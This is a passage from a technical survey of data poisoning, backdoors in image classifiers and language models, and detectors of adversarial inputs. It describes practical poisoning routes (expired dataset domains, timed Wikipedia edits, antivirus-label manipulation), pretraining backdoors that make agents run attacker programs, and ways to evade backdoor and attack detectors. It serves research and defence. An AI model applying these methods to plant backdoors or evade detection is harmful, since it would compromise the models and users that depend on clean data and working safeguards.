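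The crudest poisoning attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some labels but not the inputs. Random flips do little harm. If a tenth of the dog photographs carry random wrong labels, "dog" is still by far the most common label for pictures of dogs. Flips do more harm when the attacker concentrates them on examples similar to a target. If the data contain 20 pictures that closely resemble the target, relabelling 15 of them as "cat" may well make the classifier label the target "cat" and hardly affect overall accuracy.

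*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes what became the standard backdoor attack. The attacker takes a small set S of training images, adds a trigger to each with a function T, and gives them all the target label y_t. The victim's training then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in S} L(\theta, T(x), y_t)$$

The network learns the trigger because it is the easiest pattern for fitting the relabelled images, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise anything. In one test, a yellow square the size of a sticky note made a network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary signs barely changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor. But anyone looking through the training data might notice the mislabelled stop signs.

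### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label attacks avoid that risk. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, wanted a network to misclassify one particular photograph t, say of a fish, as a dog. They started from an ordinary photograph b of a dog and computed a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where f(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. A person who checks the poison sees a dog and approves the label "dog". During training, the network learns to put that point in feature space on the "dog" side of the boundary. The fish photograph lies at almost the same point, so it ends up on the "dog" side too. This is called feature collision.

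A single poison image worked every time when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Training all the layers let the network learn new features that separated the poison from the target, so the attack then needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) works on networks trained from scratch. Training moves the parameters a little at a time along gradients, so the attacker looks for small changes δ_i to correctly labelled images x_i that make their combined gradient point the same way as the gradient for the target x_t with the wrong label y_adv:

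$$\min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

In gradient matching, the attacker alters training images so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that makes the wrong label more likely for a target image. If the two directions match, each training step on the altered images also makes that error more likely, although the target never appears in the training data. The attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate model. With changes to about 0.1% of the images, gradient matching was the first method to cause errors of the attacker's choosing in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

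### Expired domains, timed edits and comments

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could do this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses belong to domains that have since expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve new pictures, under the original captions, to everyone who downloads the dataset later.

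Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, would have cost $60. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy, and the model trained on it mislabeled a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, they poisoned the training data to make a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsuitable for work, which it did more than 90% of the time.

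To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, so that anyone downloading the dataset can reject pictures that have changed. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this. But websites also resize, re-encode and remove pictures for legitimate reasons. About 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed within months of its release, so rejecting every mismatch would discard over 40% of the data.

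Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but model developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators can check them.

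In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulation, text extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those passed the later quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of web pages could carry an attacker's comment into the final data. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages there would therefore need a pool of roughly 190,000 web pages, including those without comments.

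Poisoning the training data doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained language models on text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When such text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, only 2.6 points of that increase remained.

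### Poison through antivirus labels

Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus products, or from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 such products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, from September 2026, describes how an attacker can exploit this practice to plant wrong labels without access to the detector or its training data. The attacker alters a file so that antivirus products misjudge it, submits it to the labelling service and hopes that developers will collect it with its wrong label.

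To make malware pass as harmless, the attacker has to find the bytes that the antivirus product recognises. The attacker overwrites the second half of the file with neutral bytes and scans it again. If the file passes, a critical byte lies in the overwritten half. Otherwise, the search moves to the first half. Repeating this about 19 times narrows the search to a single byte. The attacker neutralises that byte and looks for others until the file passes. This worked for 91% of malware files on average across 13 antivirus products.

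The altered file is almost identical to the original malware but is now labeled "harmless". The attacker also submits slightly different copies, and a detector trained on enough of them learns to accept the original malware too. In the reverse attack, the attacker submits harmless programs with added malware bytes that already trigger false alarms, and the detector learns to flag the unaltered originals.

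The researchers tested both attacks on eight detectors, with 30 malware files and 30 harmless programs as targets. They labelled a file harmless only if all 13 products passed it. The table shows how often the trained detectors misclassified the unaltered targets.

| Poisoned copies per target | Malware accepted as harmless | Harmless software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 70% | 71% |
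| 25 | 84% | 80% |
| 50 | 85% | 81% |
| 100 | 97% | 88% |

The hundred copies for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. The detectors' average score on ordinary test files, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

The evidence from the real VirusTotal is stronger for false alarms than for hidden malware. After the alterations, the average number of products that flagged a harmless program rose from 0 to 26, and dataset builders commonly label a file malicious when about 10 products flag it. For malware the average fell from 52 to 29, so those files would still have been labeled malicious. The researchers did not test whether real developers would collect the altered files. They recommend that developers limit the number of near-identical files in a dataset and run doubtful programs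 to see what they do before trusting their labels.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen words or word fragments, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

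Scattering 250 such documents through the training data was enough at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

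Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does little harm. In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

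Later work on fine-tuning supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 15 examples reliably backdoored a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23.

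A model's susceptibility to a backdoor also depends on what the backdoor is meant to do. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a trigger made models with 1 and 4 billion parameters misclassify text almost every time, but worked on Llama-3.1-8B only 2% to 15% of the time. That model was the easiest of those tested to backdoor into answering requests it should refuse.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more harmful behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They built agents that carry out requests by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a request mentioned a folder path containing a certain company's name. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and all the later training data were clean. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, gave the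 malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests, and in 51% of single attempts. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a technical note, worked far better than sample conversations, which produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 3.2% of requests.

With 250 documents, the attack failed in all of their tests. The 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. With a rarer trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rate after all the training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents nor their share explains that pattern, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the main experiment varied a lot. The 2025 result therefore seems reliable for the gibberish trigger, but 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

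### Looking for traces of poison

A defender who has the training data can look for poison in the features a trained network computes. A backdoored network gives clean speed limit signs and triggered stop signs the same label, but for different reasons, so their features may differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed activation clustering in 2018. This method takes all the training images with one label, splits their last-layer features into two groups, and checks whether the groups are clearly separate or one is unusually small.

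Spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead gives each image a score. If R(x_i) is the feature list of image i, R̄ the average for its label and v the direction in which the features vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images with one label are poisoned, the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poison is shifted by 10 in one of them. The shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75, to the variance in that direction, making it clearly larger than in the others. Poisoned images then score about 91 on average and clean ones about 1. If the attacker reduces the shift to 2, it adds only 0.19. With hundreds of feature dimensions and 1,000 images, chance alone produces larger differences in variance between directions, so v, the direction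 of greatest variance, no longer matches the direction of the shift.

Neural Cleanse (2019) needs the model and some clean images, but not the training data. For each label y, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together turn any image into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\big(\theta,\; (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,\; y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and the last term keeps the mask small. The method is much like computing an adversarial patch for every class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, its patch is probably close to a planted trigger.

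All three methods rely on assumptions that an attacker can break. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a backdoored network against a second network that learned to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones by their features. The backdoored network learned to give both kinds of input similar features, which defeated both activation clustering and spectral signatures. That attack requires control of the training, but Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, got a similar effect through the data alone. They left the correct labels on some of the triggered images, so the network had to combine the trigger with the image's other features instead of relying on the trigger alone. *WaNet* (2021) evaded Neural Cleanse by using a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger,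 which leaves no small patch to find.

The antivirus attack needs no such precautions, because its poisoned files have no trigger and already resemble ordinary ones. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested six defences, including spectral signatures, and they reduced the attack's overall success rate only from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

A newer approach uses a language model to look for backdoors. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates. Each of the seven backdoors it missed worked on at least 80% of the test tasks.

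### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Such inspections provably cannot detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan application classifier. The company could plant a backdoor and charge applicants to learn a tiny change, such as a few cents in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

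Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If the least significant digits of the application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A bank that can only submit test applications would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the model misbehaves. This guarantee does not cover someone who can read the model's parameters, because the added check might be visible there.

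The second construction withstands a full inspection of the parameters and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and trains only the final weights. The company follows the prescribed training exactly but picks random numbers that conceal a secret direction. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, which relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard to solve.

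These proofs assume that the attacker carries out the training, that the inspector has limited computing time, and that the cryptographic problems are hard. The guarantee against full inspection covers only two simple kinds of model, not modern deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. A bank could also supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them. Or it could add noise to each application, though this helps only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be.

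*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on the secrecy of many poisoning attacks. The limit applies when a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggers and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model must then learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too complex to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. In experiments on four language models, the results were consistent with the proof. The attacker planted an easy rule and the defender recovered it, but both failed with a cryptographically hard rule.

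The defender needs the training method, full access to the model and representative examples of the trigger. These examples are often the hardest to get, because a well-hidden trigger may not appear until the attacker uses it. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned examples whose inputs the attacker has optimised, as in feature collision and gradient matching.

### Poison as protection for artists

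Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) at the University of Chicago developed Nightshade for artists who want to poison their pictures to defend them against companies that train image generators on them without permission. It alters a picture of a dog, for instance, so that an image encoder computes features close to those of a cat, while people still see a dog. This is feature collision again, but the target is a generator instead of a classifier. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

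Even a dataset of billions of pictures contains relatively few of any one subject, so an attacker needs only a few altered pictures to poison it. Fewer than 100 could corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL generated for one prompt, and the damage spread to prompts with related words.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a secondary model, LightShed, that removes Nightshade's protection. Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can run it on ordinary pictures to make any number of pairs of clean and altered copies. LightShed is trained on these pairs to output the pattern that Nightshade added, or almost nothing if the picture is clean. It detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, and subtracting the estimated pattern largely restored the picture. It also worked against other protection tools, including Glaze, which the same Chicago group makes to stop generators from imitating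 an artist's style.

False positives matter little here because a developer with billions of pictures can do without some clean ones. Artists have less room for error because they can't update the protection on copies of pictures they have already published, while a developer can retrain the remover each time a new version of the tool comes out.

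## Models used to detect attacks

LightShed works on pictures that artists have already published, but a detector guarding a deployed classifier has to handle inputs that do not yet exist when the defender builds it. An attacker who knows how the detector works can design every later input to evade it.

For years, many researchers assumed that detecting attacks was easier than making a classifier robust, because detection seemed to require less. A robust classifier has to label an altered picture of a cat "cat", while a detector only has to find that something is wrong, so that the system can refuse to answer. Detection also doesn't require changing the classifier.

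### What a detector looks at

The most direct design gives the classifier one more class. Grosse and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network, computed an adversarial example from every training image, and labeled these examples as a new class, "adversarial". They then trained a second network on the original and adversarial images. For handwritten digits, this network has eleven outputs instead of ten. In the same year, Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate two-class network to distinguish original images from adversarial ones.

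Metzen and colleagues (2017) attached a sub-network to one of the classifier's middle layers to detect attacks from its activations, the numbers that layer computes, instead of from pixels. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, explain why activations should help. An altered cat image starts out close to ordinary cat images but ends up among the dogs, so at some layer its activations must change differently from those of an ordinary cat image. Their detector records the size and direction of the change that each block of layers makes to the activations, and passes these two numbers per block to a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees.

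Other detectors run a statistical test on the features. Feinman and colleagues (2017) measured how close an input lies to the training images that share its label:

$$\mathrm{density}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here X_t is the set of training images with label t, h(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how close features must be to count as near. If the classifier labels an input "dog" but its features are far from those of every dog in the training set, the density is low and the detector rejects the input. The Mahalanobis detector instead uses the distance to the class average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. A third kind uses the distances from the input to its nearest neighbours to estimate local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the number of dimensions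 over which the data around the input seem to spread.

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a test of stability. They randomly switched off some of the network's units, a technique called dropout, ran the input through the network many times, and measured how much the output probabilities varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

F_r is the network in run r, and L is the number of runs. If every run gives "cat" a probability of 100%, U is zero. If half the runs give "cat" 100% and half give "dog" 100%, U is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Researchers hoped that real images would keep their label whichever units were turned off, while the labels of adversarial examples would change.

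### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including all of the 2017 designs above, against three attackers. The first does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data and rely on attacks transferring from the copy to the original. All three use Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

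On MNIST, two of the simplest detectors appeared to work very well against the first attacker. The network with the extra class caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples and correctly classified half of the rest. The separate network caught 98%. Both detectors did worse on CIFAR-10, where neither group had claimed that its detector worked. To catch 70% of the adversarial examples there, they also flagged 40% of the unaltered pictures.

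The second attacker got past both detectors on MNIST every time. The attack needed an average L2 change of 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 with the extra class and 2.31 with the separate network, so the detectors made the changes only 10% to 13% larger. The third attacker succeeded 98% of the time both against an undefended network and against the extra class, which raised the average change from 5.1 to 5.3.

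Metzen's sub-network caught 99% of the examples made by FGSM and another simple attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner retrained it on examples from a stronger attack and found the training difficult and unstable. The retrained detector caught 81% of that attack's examples and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. When they changed the attack to evade the detector as well, the average change to an image rose by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

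### Attacking two networks as one

An attacker can use existing methods against the extra-class design, because it is a single network with eleven outputs. The attacker targets a wrong digit as usual. If the attack succeeds, that digit scores higher than the "adversarial" class, so the input is not flagged.

For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner built the missing eleventh output themselves. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and Z_D(x) the detector's raw score, which is positive if the detector considers the input adversarial. They joined the two into one function G with N + 1 outputs:

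$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

The earlier photograph has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for lorry. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra output is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and "cat" is still the largest. If the score is +0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 4 = 6, and "adversarial" is the largest. As long as the top logit is positive, the extra output is the largest exactly when the detector would reject the image.

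Suppose an attacker who wants the label "dog" has changed the logits to 3 for cat, 3.5 for dog and 1 for lorry, but the detector's score has risen to 0.4. An attack on the classifier alone could stop here, because dog has the highest logit. In G, the extra output is 1.4 × 3.5 = 4.9, which exceeds dog's 3.5 by 1.4, so the search continues until the detector's score is also below zero. Carlini and Wagner used their existing attack and replaced only the classifier's logits with the outputs of G.

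The attack multiplies the detector's score by the largest logit to keep the extra output on the same scale as the others. The attack's constant c works only if that scale stays similar throughout the search.

Later work often adds two losses instead. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, test their detector with attacks that maximise

$$\lambda_{\text{cls}}\, L_{\text{cls}}\big(f(x+\xi),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{det}}\, L_{\text{det}}\big(x+\xi,\, \text{clean}\big)$$

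where ξ (xi) is the change to the image. The first term is the classifier's error on the correct label y. The second is the error the detector would make if "clean" were the right answer, so reducing it makes the altered image look clean. The two constants set how much effort goes into each goal.

### When the first joint attack fails

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout test by putting U(x) into G in the same way, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the scale problem, since U depends on probabilities rather than logits. They then fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, which gave several ordinary networks, and looked for one change to the image that made all of them output the target label. When all the networks agree on an image, its U is low.

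This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 and was nearly visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1 but was still not close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. Testing only the first joint attack would have made the detector look far stronger.

The density test was harder to evade on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an attack with an added penalty for low density still succeeded, but its average change was 3.81, which people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even without a special attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image.

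The success of a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel is also due to MNIST. The detector splits each image into principal components, patterns ordered by how much the training images vary along them, and looks for unusual weight on the last ones. Adversarial digits have such weight only because the pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black and attacks turn some of them slightly grey. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the clean and adversarial ones.

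The simplest of the ten defences blurred each image before classifying it, which undid 80% of the attacks designed without accounting for the blur. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the start of the network, and attacks designed against the network with that layer included didn't need to change the image any more than before.

Of the ten detectors, those that used a second neural network or extra layers were the least effective. This is perhaps unsurprising, since such a detector has the same weakness as the classifier it protects. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers proposing new detectors to attack them directly, test them on more than MNIST, and report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

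### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers kept claiming high detection rates for new detectors, and disproving each claim usually took a separate attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a way to judge such claims before anyone has attacked the detector.

Tramèr proves that two kinds of robustness claim are equivalent if computing time does not matter. For example, 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, for a classifier that may reject inputs, is equivalent to 90% at 4/255 for one that must classify every input. Experts would have doubted the 4/255 claim at once in 2022, when the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. The 8/255 claim is harder to judge directly because it covers larger changes but allows rejection.

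The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one model that outputs either a label or a rejection. The model is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a model, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂ that someone may have altered, it works as follows:

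1. Run the model on x̂. If the model gives a label, output that label.
2. If the model rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the model does not reject, and output its label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the model does not reject it. The search may find some other input x′ first, but that input cannot be far from x. By the triangle inequality,

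$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

The model either correctly labels or rejects every input within ε of x. It did not reject x′, so the label it gave x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image for which the original model was robust at ε.

In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect four flipped bits can correct two. The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of one it labels differently. However, the detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier was not robust.

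Nobody could run the search in step 2 exhaustively, because a single CIFAR-10 image has about 10^2,930 others within 4/255 of it. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem as a test of plausibility. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, but it needs enormous computing power each time it labels an image. Nobody knows how to make a classifier robust by using more computing power in this way. The evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness, since networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images can classify all of their attacked training images correctly and still fail on many new ones.

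### Fourteen published claims

To apply the test, Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy that each of 14 published detectors claimed. Most papers gave only error rates, so he used a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{ordinary error rate})$$

One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 was claimed to have a false positive rate of 20% and to miss 19% of attacks with an L2 change of up to 4. It protected a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5%. By the theorem, these figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. The claim for another detector implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%.

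The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any in existence, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Tests with adaptive attacks could also give wrong results. One MNIST detector supposedly withstood L2 changes of up to 8.9, but this is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large can replace one digit with another.

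Robust detection may still be possible under the theorem. A surprising detection claim may be true, but it would also imply a breakthrough in classification and should be scrutinized as one. The theorem also allows for detectors that are fast where equally robust classifiers would be impractically slow.

The proof is limited in scope too. It needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch does not, because two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one small patch. It covers only models that judge one input at a time, not defences that compare an input with earlier queries. It also counts every rejection of an altered image as a success for the defender, so a detector could satisfy the definition perfectly and still reject a harmless picture that someone had altered slightly to get it rejected.

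Tramèr considers the comparison less informative for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, because unlimited computing power would clearly help to produce such proofs. The published figures still match the theorem closely. The best certified detector he cites had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

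The detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) is a second classifier, called the verifier. It starts as a copy of the protected classifier, which then stays fixed while the verifier goes on training. At each step, the training program computes a hard example by changing an image with the correct label y, within 8/255, to minimise

$$L\big(f(u),\, r\big) \;-\; L\big(g(u),\, y\big) \;+\; 0.05\, S(u, r)$$

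Here u is the altered image, f the classifier, g the verifier and r a wrong label. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. The last term, S, penalizes activations that do not resemble those of real images in class r. The verifier then learns to give u its correct label.

The system checks how much probability the verifier gives to the label the classifier chose. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" only 3%, the image is suspicious. The system rejects an image if this probability is below a threshold, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far set for each label so that it would reject about 5% of clean images.

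They then attacked the classifier and verifier together. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, 57% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The rate was nearly the same for the attack used in training and two others, one of which started from the results of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. In the same kind of test across three datasets, attacks got past older detectors based on the classifier's confidence, the Mahalanobis distance or the activations 97% to 100% of the time.

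Nearly all of the improvement came from training on attacks against the verifier itself. In a run without this training, 99.8% of the attacks got through. The penalty S, called "signature-guided training" in the paper's subtitle, made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but worse at detecting attacks. Without S, only 51% of the attacks got through.

Under an L2 limit of 3.0, 96% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against a verifier that had never trained on attacks of this kind. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the same L2 attack got past the verifier only 38% of the time. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 on STL-10 at its original size of 96 by 96 pixels, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively loose on CIFAR-10 and tight on STL-10. This difference may explain much of the verifier's apparent weakness to unfamiliar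 attacks.

Tramèr's test gives no reason to doubt these figures, but they suggest that a detector able to withstand direct attack performs only modestly. The classifier's ordinary error rate was 7%, the false positive rate was nearly 6%, and 57% of attacks were missed, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. The implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of 30% at 4/255, well below the 79% that real classifiers had reached by 2022.

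### Prompts and neighbours

Other detectors from 2026 protect CLIP and similar models. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares a picture with 70 general prompts on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. If an attack makes the model mistake a cat for a dog, the picture's similarity to "dog" may look ordinary, but its similarities to the other prompts may form an unusual pattern. The detector summarises this pattern in 43 numbers, including how much it changes when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network uses them to decide whether the picture was attacked.

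Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC against PGD was about 99%, but it fell to 82% when the attack accounted for the detector. Averaged over three attacks that accounted for the detector, it was 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between embeddings averaged 65% to 75% under the same conditions.

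A detector with an AUC of 79% can still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. The verifier had that AUC on CIFAR-10, and it detected only 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. (The share that got through was 57% rather than 61% because the thresholds in use flagged slightly more than 5% of clean images.) The prompt-based detector may do better or worse than this, since detectors with the same AUC can differ at low false positive rates. It is also slow, taking about 29 milliseconds per image compared with 6 for the simpler detectors, because it runs the image encoder on four versions of every image.

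In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect attacks using only distances between embeddings. They observe that the embeddings of clean pictures lie mostly along a few directions, and argue that attacks push a picture off this region and so away from its neighbours. One version of their detector averages the distances to the ten nearest clean embeddings, and another uses LID. Their attacker knows the model and the type of score, and subtracts a tenth of the score from the attack's objective. However, the attacker has to compute the score with a different batch of clean pictures from the one the detector uses.

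The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k, a dataset of captioned photographs, for attacks that alter only the image. The models ALBEF and TCL combine image and text in additional layers.

| Model | Neighbour distance, detector ignored | Neighbour distance, detector included | LID, detector ignored | LID, detector included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 100% | 68% | 98% | 84% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61% | 99% | 32% |
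| ALBEF | 100% | 51% | 95% | 72% |
| TCL | 96% | 51% | 91% | 77% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains effective under adaptive attack is fair for only some combinations. A result of 51% is no better than guessing, and at 32% the detector scored adversarial pictures as more normal than clean ones. Results were better on another dataset, COCO, at 68% to 74% for neighbour distance and 84% to 93% for LID.

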